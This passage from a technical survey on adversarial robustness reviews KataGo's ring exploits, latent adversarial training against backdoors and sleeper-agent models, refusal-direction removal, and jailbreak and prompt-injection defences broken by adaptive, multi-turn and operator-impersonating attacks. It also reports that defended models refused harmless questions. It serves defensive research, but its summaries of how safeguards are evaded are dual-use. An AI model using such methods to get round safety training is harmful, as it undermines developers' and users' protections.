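The two separate adversaries are closer to an outside attacker, who would not have the networks and adversaries from the intermediate rounds. They won easily at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97 percent of games against the undefended network. Nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against attacks trained with little compute when it searched deeply. Winning attacks at high search still existed. The ninth-round adversary won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, although it had practised only against opponents with up to 512.

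The training also made the network slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network beat it in 66 percent of games.

All nine adversaries used rings. The rings differed in size, position and especially the group inside, which was very large in the second round and a small diamond in the ninth. The separate adversary that started from the early version also ended up with a ring, a long one full of stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others, but the networks had to learn them one at a time.

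### A different architecture

KataGo and the other Go programs beaten by the attack use convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can pass information between any two of them.

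The transformer learned from self-play, without adversarial training, so this experiment tests the architecture alone. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. This further training used less compute than the 563 GPU-days spent on the transformer, which was itself a small amount compared with KataGo's training.

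The weakness therefore doesn't depend on convolution, though a much deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, the attack's average chance of success fell from 70.4 to 23.9 percent. But that adversary was fixed, and KataGo's retrained networks also did well against it until someone trained it further.

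### How broad were the training positions?

The renewed cyclic attacks and the gift attack expose different failures. Wu trained KataGo on the right family of positions, rings, but his examples covered too little of it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu lists some of the ways rings vary. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided, and each group may have many liberties or few. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and an adversary needs only one that the network gets wrong.

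Whether these attacks fell outside the source threat model depends on how one defines it. If it was "any attack that uses a ring", it included them, and the training failed to make KataGo robust within it. If it was only the positions that Wu wrote down and those that self-play reached from them, the new rings probably fell outside it. People recognise a family of Go positions like this by its general idea, so it lacks the exact boundary of an L-infinity ball, and a designer can easily assume that training on some members protects against the rest.

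The gift attack lay outside the threat model on either reading. It involves no ring, so adding more kinds of ring to the training positions would not have reliably prevented it. The developer describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search corrects it more easily. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The rule hardly ever affects the best move, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so his best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule.

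Adding examples of the gift attack reduced the old adversary's success to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against the May 2024 network, so variants of this attack may also remain. It is also unknown how many other kinds of attack exist. Of the two adversaries that started from the early version without rings, one found the gift attack and the other returned to rings. Two adversaries are too few to estimate how much a wider search would find.

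### Too little data or too few rounds?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences generalise poorly and that the training lacked diversity. They suspect self-play is at fault, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly. But since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

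Another possible explanation is that KataGo trained on too few adversarial games. Wu's initial share was only 0.08 percent, and he had to preserve the program's ordinary strength. The nine-round experiment used a share more than 200 times larger and still left the network vulnerable, so quantity is probably not the whole explanation. But most of those games repeated the patterns of a few adversaries. A better test would keep the number of adversarial games fixed and vary how many kinds of ring they contain, then attack each network with a newly trained adversary.

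Wu attributes the failure to a shortage of data and poor generalisation. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that rings are very rare in self-play, so the network applies rules of thumb from ordinary groups to them. One rule is to judge whether an eye is real by counting the enemy stones at its corners, which can fail when a group loops back on itself. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

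The other possibility is that nine rounds were too few. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the network used 16 or more visits, so the network learned little from them about stronger attacks. Each adversary also started from the previous one, which probably kept all nine within the same family. The separate adversaries' failure at 4,096 visits suggests that the process was making progress, but the experiment does not show what more rounds would have achieved.

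More rounds would take a lot of compute, however. Each round took about 600 GPU-days on average, nearly all of it spent on the attack. A hundred rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues recommend finding ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. In all their experiments, the attacker could practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as the compute budget allowed.

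### Newer KataGo networks

KataGo has become stronger since these tests. Its training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, and the April network has the highest reliable rating. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. These improvements do not show whether the newer networks resist cyclic attacks. The ratings come from games among KataGo networks, and the mid-2022 network was also the strongest of its time when it lost 97 percent of games to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

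In July 2026, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so his victory is not evidence of an exploit.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough ring with the right combination of features can defeat the network.

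## Training against perturbations of internal activations

David Wu could add ring attacks and the gift attack to KataGo's training only after someone had found them. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this dependence on known attacks. During training, an adversary perturbs the network's internal activations, so the designer doesn't need to know which input would cause a failure.

### Moving the attack inside the network

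Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network at one of its internal layers. The lower part f turns an input x into that layer's activations, and the upper part g turns those activations into an answer. For a budget ε, the ordinary and latent training objectives are

ordinary: min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

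latent: min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here θ contains the parameters of both parts, and the sum runs over the training examples. PGD searches for δ in both cases. Casper and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

The method is meant for failures such as backdoors (also called trojans), which are hidden rules that make a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose one activation is 10 when a secret phrase appears in a message and 0 otherwise, and the network gives a harmful answer whenever the activation exceeds 3. Small changes to an ordinary message leave the activation at 0, so attacking the input this way doesn't produce the harmful answer. An attacker who can change activations by up to 4 can set it to 4 and get the harmful answer without knowing the phrase. Training against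 this attack then has to weaken the link between that activation and the answer.

The budget ε still matters because the network might learn to ignore the activation up to 4 but misbehave at 10. For a fixed network, the coverage inequality applies only if every input x′ that the real attacker may send satisfies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε. Any protection against inputs that move the activations farther than ε depends on transfer.

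Casper and colleagues hypothesize that deeper layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to find by searching inputs may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations. They do not aim to resist attackers who can edit activations.

### Choosing the layer and the budget

Casper and colleagues found no principled rule for either choice. They tried different layers and kept those that gave good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked inputs. They used a late layer in the image classifier, just before the final averaging step, and an early layer in the language models, the third of 24 or the fourth of 32. In their published comparison of layers for text classification, they scored each layer on the held-out attacks. A designer facing an unknown attack could not do this, so the results below may be somewhat optimistic.

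Activations have no common scale, whereas a budget of 8/255 means the same thing for every pixel. Doubling every activation at the attacked layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a fixed budget then allows only half as large a change relative to the activations. Casper and colleagues tried scaling each activation's permitted change by how much that activation normally varies, which made no clear difference. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch of examples, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions. They ended up training at many budgets and comparing the results.

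Later limits on the attack vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 budget of 6.0 at four depths of a language model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets no budget and limits the attack only by its number of steps.

### Held-out attacks and backdoors

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues implanted eight backdoors in a network and then fine-tuned it on clean data. They compared latent training with input-space training and with random perturbations of the activations.

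The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four backdoors used a small patch as their trigger, and four used a natural feature that already appeared in some pictures. The held-out attacks were 18 distortions from the enlarged ImageNet-UA collection. The text classifier had to recognise passages describing someone being injured, and its held-out attacks were misleading passages written by people. The text generator, Llama-2-7B-chat, was first trained on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text. It was then fine-tuned on desirable text alone to test how well it forgot the undesirable part.

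Casper and colleagues plotted robustness against accuracy on ordinary inputs for many saved versions of each network, and calculated the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs. The percentages in the table measure how much more latent training enlarged this area than input-space training did, not percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Test | Latent compared with input-space training |
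|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 18 held-out attacks | 68% larger improvement |
| Image classification | patch backdoors | 68% larger improvement |
| Image classification | natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% larger improvement |
| Text classification | human-written attacks | 1.1% larger improvement |
| Text classification | backdoors | 1.0% larger improvement |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | undesirable text | about equal |
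| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | backdoors | latent better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | undesirable text | latent better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | backdoors | input-space better |

The large gains are all in image classification. The text experiments also make a narrower comparison than the label "input-space" suggests. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Text cannot change by small amounts, so the "input-space" attacker perturbed these embeddings, which are already internal to the network. The text experiments therefore compare perturbing the first internal stage with perturbing a stage a few layers later.

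The text backdoors were also simpler than the one in the example above. Each classifier backdoor was a single mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data, and each generator backdoor was a nonsense sentence that began with a keyword. Removing them required the network to forget a memorised string rather than a general rule.

### Training that reduced robustness

Input-space training on norm-bounded noise made the image classifier more vulnerable to the held-out distortions. In most training runs, most saved versions were less robust than the network before adversarial training. Kang and colleagues had found the opposite on attacks from the same collection. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their own runs improved robustness. They trained their networks for only one pass through the data, which may explain part of the difference. At the least, the benefit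 Kang and colleagues measured depends on how the network is trained.

In the text-generation experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2 on data without triggers made it reproduce the implanted sentences more readily under some settings and stopping times. This happened with input-space training, latent training and random perturbations. Since random perturbations had the same effect, the adversarial search cannot be the only cause, and the fine-tuning itself may be responsible. A designer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor has grown stronger, and so cannot choose a better time to stop.

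Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a "sleeper agent", a language model designed to behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor instead of removing it. This is possibly because examples without the real trigger reward the model for behaving well when the trigger is absent, and the model can do so by recognising the trigger more precisely.

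### Aiming at a known kind of failure

The attacker in Casper and colleagues' experiments only tries to raise the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a specific goal. For each prompt x they supplied a harmful answer ỹ as well as a harmless answer y. The attacker looks for

δ = the perturbation within budget that minimises loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

and the model then trains to give y in spite of it. The designer still does not need to know the trigger or the wording of an attack, but does need examples of the unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L2 budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

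They tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
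| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

None of these attacks appeared in training. The last column combines perturbations of embeddings and deeper layers, so it does not isolate the benefit of perturbing deeper layers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. On Llama-2, the method needed about 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, a defence that trains on real token attacks, and matched or beat it on all but one measure.

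Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had prepared. They assumed that the designer knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like but did not know the trigger. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The comparison method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows results for four of the five models.

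| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent training | The same model without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, while latent training again largely suppressed it. This is the best evidence that training with latent perturbations can repair a failure whose trigger the designer has never seen. The repair is probably incomplete, since every model still scored lower with its trigger than without it.

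Studies disagree on whether latent training helps remove knowledge from models. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it helped a method called RMU erase hazardous biology knowledge from one model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding latent training to RMU made erasure slightly worse in Llama-3-8B. The model answered 32 percent of the test questions correctly with latent training and 26 percent with RMU alone. After the most effective attack on the input, the figures were 39 and 34 percent.

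### An unstructured set in a learned space

In the terms of control engineering, latent adversarial training uses an unstructured threat model, because the perturbation may point in any direction and only its size has a limit. Its advantage over noise on pixels or embeddings comes from where the designer places the ball. A short distance between activations can correspond to a large change in the input, such as a new trigger word. The set of inputs within reach is

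{x′ : ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε}

which resembles the perceptual sets that Laidlaw and colleagues built from a network's own features. As in their self-bounded training, the set shifts as the network learns.

In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared the approach to designing a building for five times its maximum load. A floor that can hold five tonnes can also hold one, but a larger ball of activations offers the same assurance only if it contains the states that real attacks produce, and nobody has shown that it does for jailbreaks.

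Other methods add structure. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from evidence that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, an attacker can remove it from an activation vector h by computing

h′ = h − r(r · h)

Yu and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak act much like removing the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal, and that this removal approximates the worst-case perturbation. They therefore trained models to refuse harmful requests even with that direction removed, which takes considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also trains against this removal,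 then adds a correction for models that have begun to refuse harmless requests.

Unstructured training can change how a model encodes refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B with a latent-trained version and an embedding-trained version. In the latent-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with roughly 54 percent in the original, although they had expected latent training to spread refusal over many directions. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 16.9 percent of harmful requests, the original 20.4 percent and the embedding-trained model 38.1 percent. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, but embedding perturbations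 clearly gave better protection. Removing the direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective attack on all three models.

A perturbation's position matters as well as its direction. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a small trainable correction to the activations of classifiers built from language models. When only the last token was corrected, attacks on several tokens at the end of the text still worked. The paper proved that later layers can carry the disturbance from uncorrected tokens into the last token. Correcting a whole window of tokens helped, unless the correction was in a very late layer.

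### States that no prompt can produce

A latent attacker can create activations that no input would produce. Casper and colleagues consider this a strength, because these activations may represent failures that the designer has not found. But the model could also lose some ordinary performance by learning to resist activations that never arise.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability that a steered state exactly matches the state produced by some prompt is zero. This is because a model with a limited prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, while its activations can take infinitely many values.

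*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines when a network's building blocks can produce every possible output. If every block can, the whole network can too. This does not contradict the first result, because a block may be able to produce any activation when given all possible vectors, but a finite list of prompts supplies only finitely many of them.

Exact matching is too strict a test for latent training, however. A random change a billion times smaller than the usual budget would also fail to match any state a prompt can produce, yet it would hardly affect the model's answer. The test should be whether a prompt can come close enough to the perturbed state to cause the same failure, and Mishra and colleagues do not answer that question. Their experiments on small models suggest that steering and prompting can work differently. When they put 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers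 before a request, the model often complied, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

They also tested a latent-trained Llama-3-8B. Forcing its answer to begin with the word "Here" never produced a harmful answer, although the same attack worked on the original model 92.8 percent of the time. Steering the latent-trained model's activations still succeeded 91.0 percent of the time, even though its training had used perturbed activations. Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe perturbs activations only on the prompt, whereas steering also acts on the answer as the model writes it, so the training did not cover steering. The result on text matters more for a company that keeps its model's parameters private, but anyone who downloads an open model can steer it.

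In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain why training on embedding perturbations that no real prompt can produce can protect against real prompts. They proved an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer under attacks on its actual input, and the bound falls as training allows larger perturbations in embedding space. The proof covers linear transformers that solve regression problems, which are far simpler than chat models.

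Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which they had tried to erase biology knowledge. The versions more vulnerable to latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks on the input, though the correlation was weaker for private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. They found no clear correlation in nine models trained to resist jailbreaks, but that is too small a sample to be conclusive.

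### Fewer examples, or more varied ones

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) states that latent training needs more than 150,000 examples and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth as many, using statements about personality traits instead of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the procedure, in which perturbations push the model to agree with an undesirable statement and the model is trained to keep disagreeing. He et al. instead reduced the computation per training step by 29.6 percent, with a moderate loss of robustness, by searching for perturbations on a slimmed-down copy of the model and using their small correction.

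Hu and colleagues found a weakness that neither saving addresses. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that would naturally precede a given harmful answer. The table shows percentage attack success rates against versions of Llama-3-8B. The Best-of-N attack sends many random variations of a request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts |
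|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 |
| Latent perturbations | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 |
| Embedding perturbations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 |
| Diffusion-written prompts and embedding perturbations | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |

Latent training almost eliminated some attacks but did little against fluent prompts of a kind absent from its training data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training data that covers too few of the ways to phrase a harmful request. In Dai and colleagues' decomposition, this failure would belong to the sample part rather than the threat-model part. The distinction is less clear for language than for photographs, because a reworded request can count as either a new example or an altered version of an old one.

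The last two rows show that varied prompts and perturbations protect against different attacks. The model remained vulnerable to Best-of-N when trained on varied prompts without perturbations, and to fluent rewording when trained with perturbations around a narrow set of prompts. These rows do not show how well the new training handles unforeseen attacks, because the same method produced the diffusion-written prompts for both training and testing. Increasing the number of prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54 to 22 percent. Training on prompts that rarely worked even on the original model helped much less.

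## Chat models trained against known jailbreaks and prompt injections

Hu and colleagues' fluent prompts defeated latent adversarial training because its training data lacked such phrasings. Other defences for chat models have the same problem more directly, because developers train the model on attacks they already know and rely on transfer for the rest. This has worked well against attacks that resemble those used in training, and much less well against other kinds.

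### A list in place of a norm ball

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. An injected instruction might tell an assistant to send private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection.

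Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no natural norm ball. A small change in pixel values leaves a picture's label correct, but deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Two requests for the same information may also share no words, or be in different languages. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow some changes that alter the meaning and forbid many that preserve it.

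An attacker on a chat model doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an original input. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, a test with 510 harmful behaviours, that the attacker may send any input that makes the model produce the unwanted output. The perturbation set is therefore every string the model accepts. Even if a designer considers only 20 extra tokens at the end of a request, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possibilities.

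In practice, the threat model becomes a list of attack families, such as role-play, fictional framing, disguised spelling, rewording by another model and optimised strings of tokens. The designer also makes assumptions about how many turns the conversation has, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can see only the model's answers, its output probabilities as well, or all of its parameters.

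Researchers usually report the attack success rate for a behaviour y over N attack prompts:

ASR = (1/N) [c(f(x₁), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, and the judge c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula averages over the prompts that one attack produced, so it doesn't measure the worst case over everything an attacker could send.

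The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) scored the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. A rule that looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 40.8 percent, while a language model that read the content gave 18.4 percent. The gap arose partly because the rule missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

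In the same study, results depended heavily on the attack family. Across seven open models, plain harmful requests succeeded 7.7 percent of the time and disguised or encoded ones 62.3 percent, though the content judge rated only 7.1 percent of the answers to disguised requests as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman call their results provisional because they have not yet checked that judge against human labels. Under their threat model, an attacker can try repeatedly and learn from the answers, but the study used only fixed prompts and sent each one once.

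### A model trained on optimised suffixes

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a single attack, GCG. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen compliant opening. Producing one such prompt took about 20 minutes on a powerful GPU, far too long to generate prompts from scratch at every training step.

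Their method, R2D2, instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step it picks eight, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains on the result. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps, to keep the prompts varied. The whole run took 500 steps, or 16 hours on eight chips. Two terms in the loss deal with the attack:

away = −log(1 − P(t | x)) and toward = −log P(refusal | x)

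The first term falls as the compliant opening becomes less likely, from 2.30 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.9 to 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The second term falls as a standard refusal becomes more likely. A third term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on the benchmark's 400 text behaviours. Zephyr has the same base model as R2D2 and similar fine-tuning, but no adversarial training. Meta trained Llama 2 against attacks found over several rounds of manual red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures).

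| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt, a similar token search | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Plain request | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| Jailbreak templates collected from users | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Templates altered by a search (AutoDAN) | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Another model writes requests from examples | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
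| Another model rewrites the request repeatedly (PAIR) | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| The same, with a branching search (TAP) | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2's robustness transferred almost completely to other token searches and substantially to human-written templates, but R2D2 reduced the success of TAP by less than six points. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness to many attacks may require training on several different ones.

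Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern and did worst against the token search. It differs from R2D2 in its base model and all its other safety training, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, each model did best against attacks resembling those it had trained on.

The detailed results suggest that R2D2's score against GCG is misleading. For the 100 behaviours that come with a background document, R2D2 complied with 48 percent of plain requests but only 21 percent of requests with a GCG suffix. The model may have learned to refuse requests with strange suffixes. Alternatively, GCG may have failed because it aims for an opening to the answer that training had specifically suppressed, while other harmful answers remained easy to obtain. Mazeika and colleagues did not test either explanation. Under both, GCG's low success rate would overstate the model's robustness, much as masked gradients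 do in image classifiers.

### Human testers with many turns

R2D2's designers changed the attack but used only single messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences for Llama-3-8B against human jailbreaks that span several messages. They excluded defences that, like R2D2, had been trained against one particular attack. One of the four was the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues. Two others, RR and the commercial system Cygnet, alter a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The fourth, DERTA, trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer.

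Experienced red teamers attacked each defence through an ordinary chat window. They tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started again. A reviewer and then a language model had to confirm every success. For comparison, six automated attacks sent single messages, and a behaviour counts as a success in the table if any of the six elicited it. Figures are percentages.

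| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The zero for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests, so it is not directly comparable with the other entries. Even so, the automated results would have been a poor guide to choosing a defence, because Cygnet looked safer than RR in them but people broke it more often.

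About 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. In some, each message looked harmless, but together they made a harmful request. Li and colleagues suggest that developers had not accounted for multi-turn attacks, since refusal training mostly uses short, single-turn conversations.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. The human testers also used skill and judgement, could change how random the model's answers were, and had a time limit instead of a computation limit. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison of human and automated attacks, and leave restricting people to a single turn for future work. Greater access to the model cannot explain the difference, because the testers saw only its answers, while two of the automated attacks used its parameters.

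Several testers also complained that the defended models refused harmless questions or answered them with gibberish. The models therefore gained some of their robustness to automated attacks by becoming less useful to ordinary users.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues stayed closer to the defenders' own set-ups and improved the attacks. They examined 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The defenders had mostly tested them by replaying known attack prompts, or by running a general-purpose search with little computation and no adjustment for the defence.

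Their adaptive attacks all repeat a loop of proposing attack texts, scoring the model's responses, and using the promising texts to improve the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the texts and learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model suggests mutations for an evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

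Three of the 12 defences train the chat model itself on adversarial examples. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks. The evolutionary search raised that to 96 percent in the same setting. The attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, another defence against injection, and reached 100 percent on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, which Li and colleagues list as RR. Many of the successful texts against the injection defences were written to look like instructions from the system's operator.

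Separate detectors trained on known attacks did little better. The adaptive search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computation, as is usual in security research, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so these rates do not measure how much work an attack takes. They acknowledge that detectors still stop some unsophisticated attackers. The results also do not show that automated attacks now find most weaknesses. On a selected set of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors succeeded in every case. The human result pools the efforts of many people, however, so it does not show that a typical competitor beat the search.

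Nasr and colleagues conclude from image classifiers that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks does not generalise, but that optimising the attacks during training can make a model robust within the space of attacks searched. R2D2, which optimised its attacks throughout training, fits both claims. It resisted token searches well, but most of that protection did not extend to rewording.

### Separating a weak search from a wrong threat model

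In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came close to separating the effects of a weak search during training from those of a wrong threat model. They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, trained them against one attack and tested them against another. Using classifiers removes the need for a judge, since an attack succeeds when it changes a correct label into a wrong one.

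The random attack and this version of GCG both add ten tokens to the end of the text, so they have the same perturbation set, but only GCG searches it well. BEAST, a third attack, adds 25 tokens and does not use gradients.

| Training attack | Test attack | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | better search, same set | small models improved from over 95 to under 75 percent attack success; larger ones improved less |
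| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | weaker search, longer string | strong transfer at every size |
| GCG at the end | GCG near the end | position | larger models kept most of their robustness; smaller ones kept less |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | position | no size transferred well |

The first row is a failure of search. When Howe and colleagues trained with GCG instead of random tokens, GCG's success rate eventually fell below 5 percent at every model size. The threat model was already adequate, and training with better attacks fixed the problem.

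In the last row, training and testing used the same strong search, but the test attack put its tokens at the start of the text instead of the end. More rounds of training on suffixes did not fix this weakness. The designer would have had to add the new position to the threat model. This result needs repeating, because attacks at the start of a text take much more computation and so it comes from only one training run at each model size, on the spam task.

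The failures of chat models can also be sorted by whether the successful attack fell within the designer's threat model. StruQ assumed that an attacker could write anything in the data portion of the input, and measured whether the model could be made to print a fixed phrase. The attack by Nasr and colleagues kept to both conditions, so the training examples had covered that threat model too thinly. The human testers' long conversations, by contrast, fell outside any threat model limited to one message, and a stronger search over single messages would not have produced them.

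R2D2's weakness to rewording could belong to either group, depending on its threat model. Rewording lies outside the threat model if that covered only token suffixes, but if it covered any request for these behaviours, rewording lies inside it and the search was too narrow. The same ambiguity arose with KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped formations.

Weak search is also harder to fix in text than in images, because no attack on language models is as quick and reliable as PGD. According to Nasr and colleagues, gradient-based attacks on text remain unreliable, and GCG normally uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to optimise one short suffix. Optimising the attack during training helps only to the extent that the optimiser can find strong attacks. Data Sentinel, a detector that Nasr and colleagues broke, was trained with a min-max objective like the one used for image classifiers.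 Its designers reported almost no missed attacks, but the new attack made the model perform the attacker's task about as well as if it had no defence.

### Model size and variety in training

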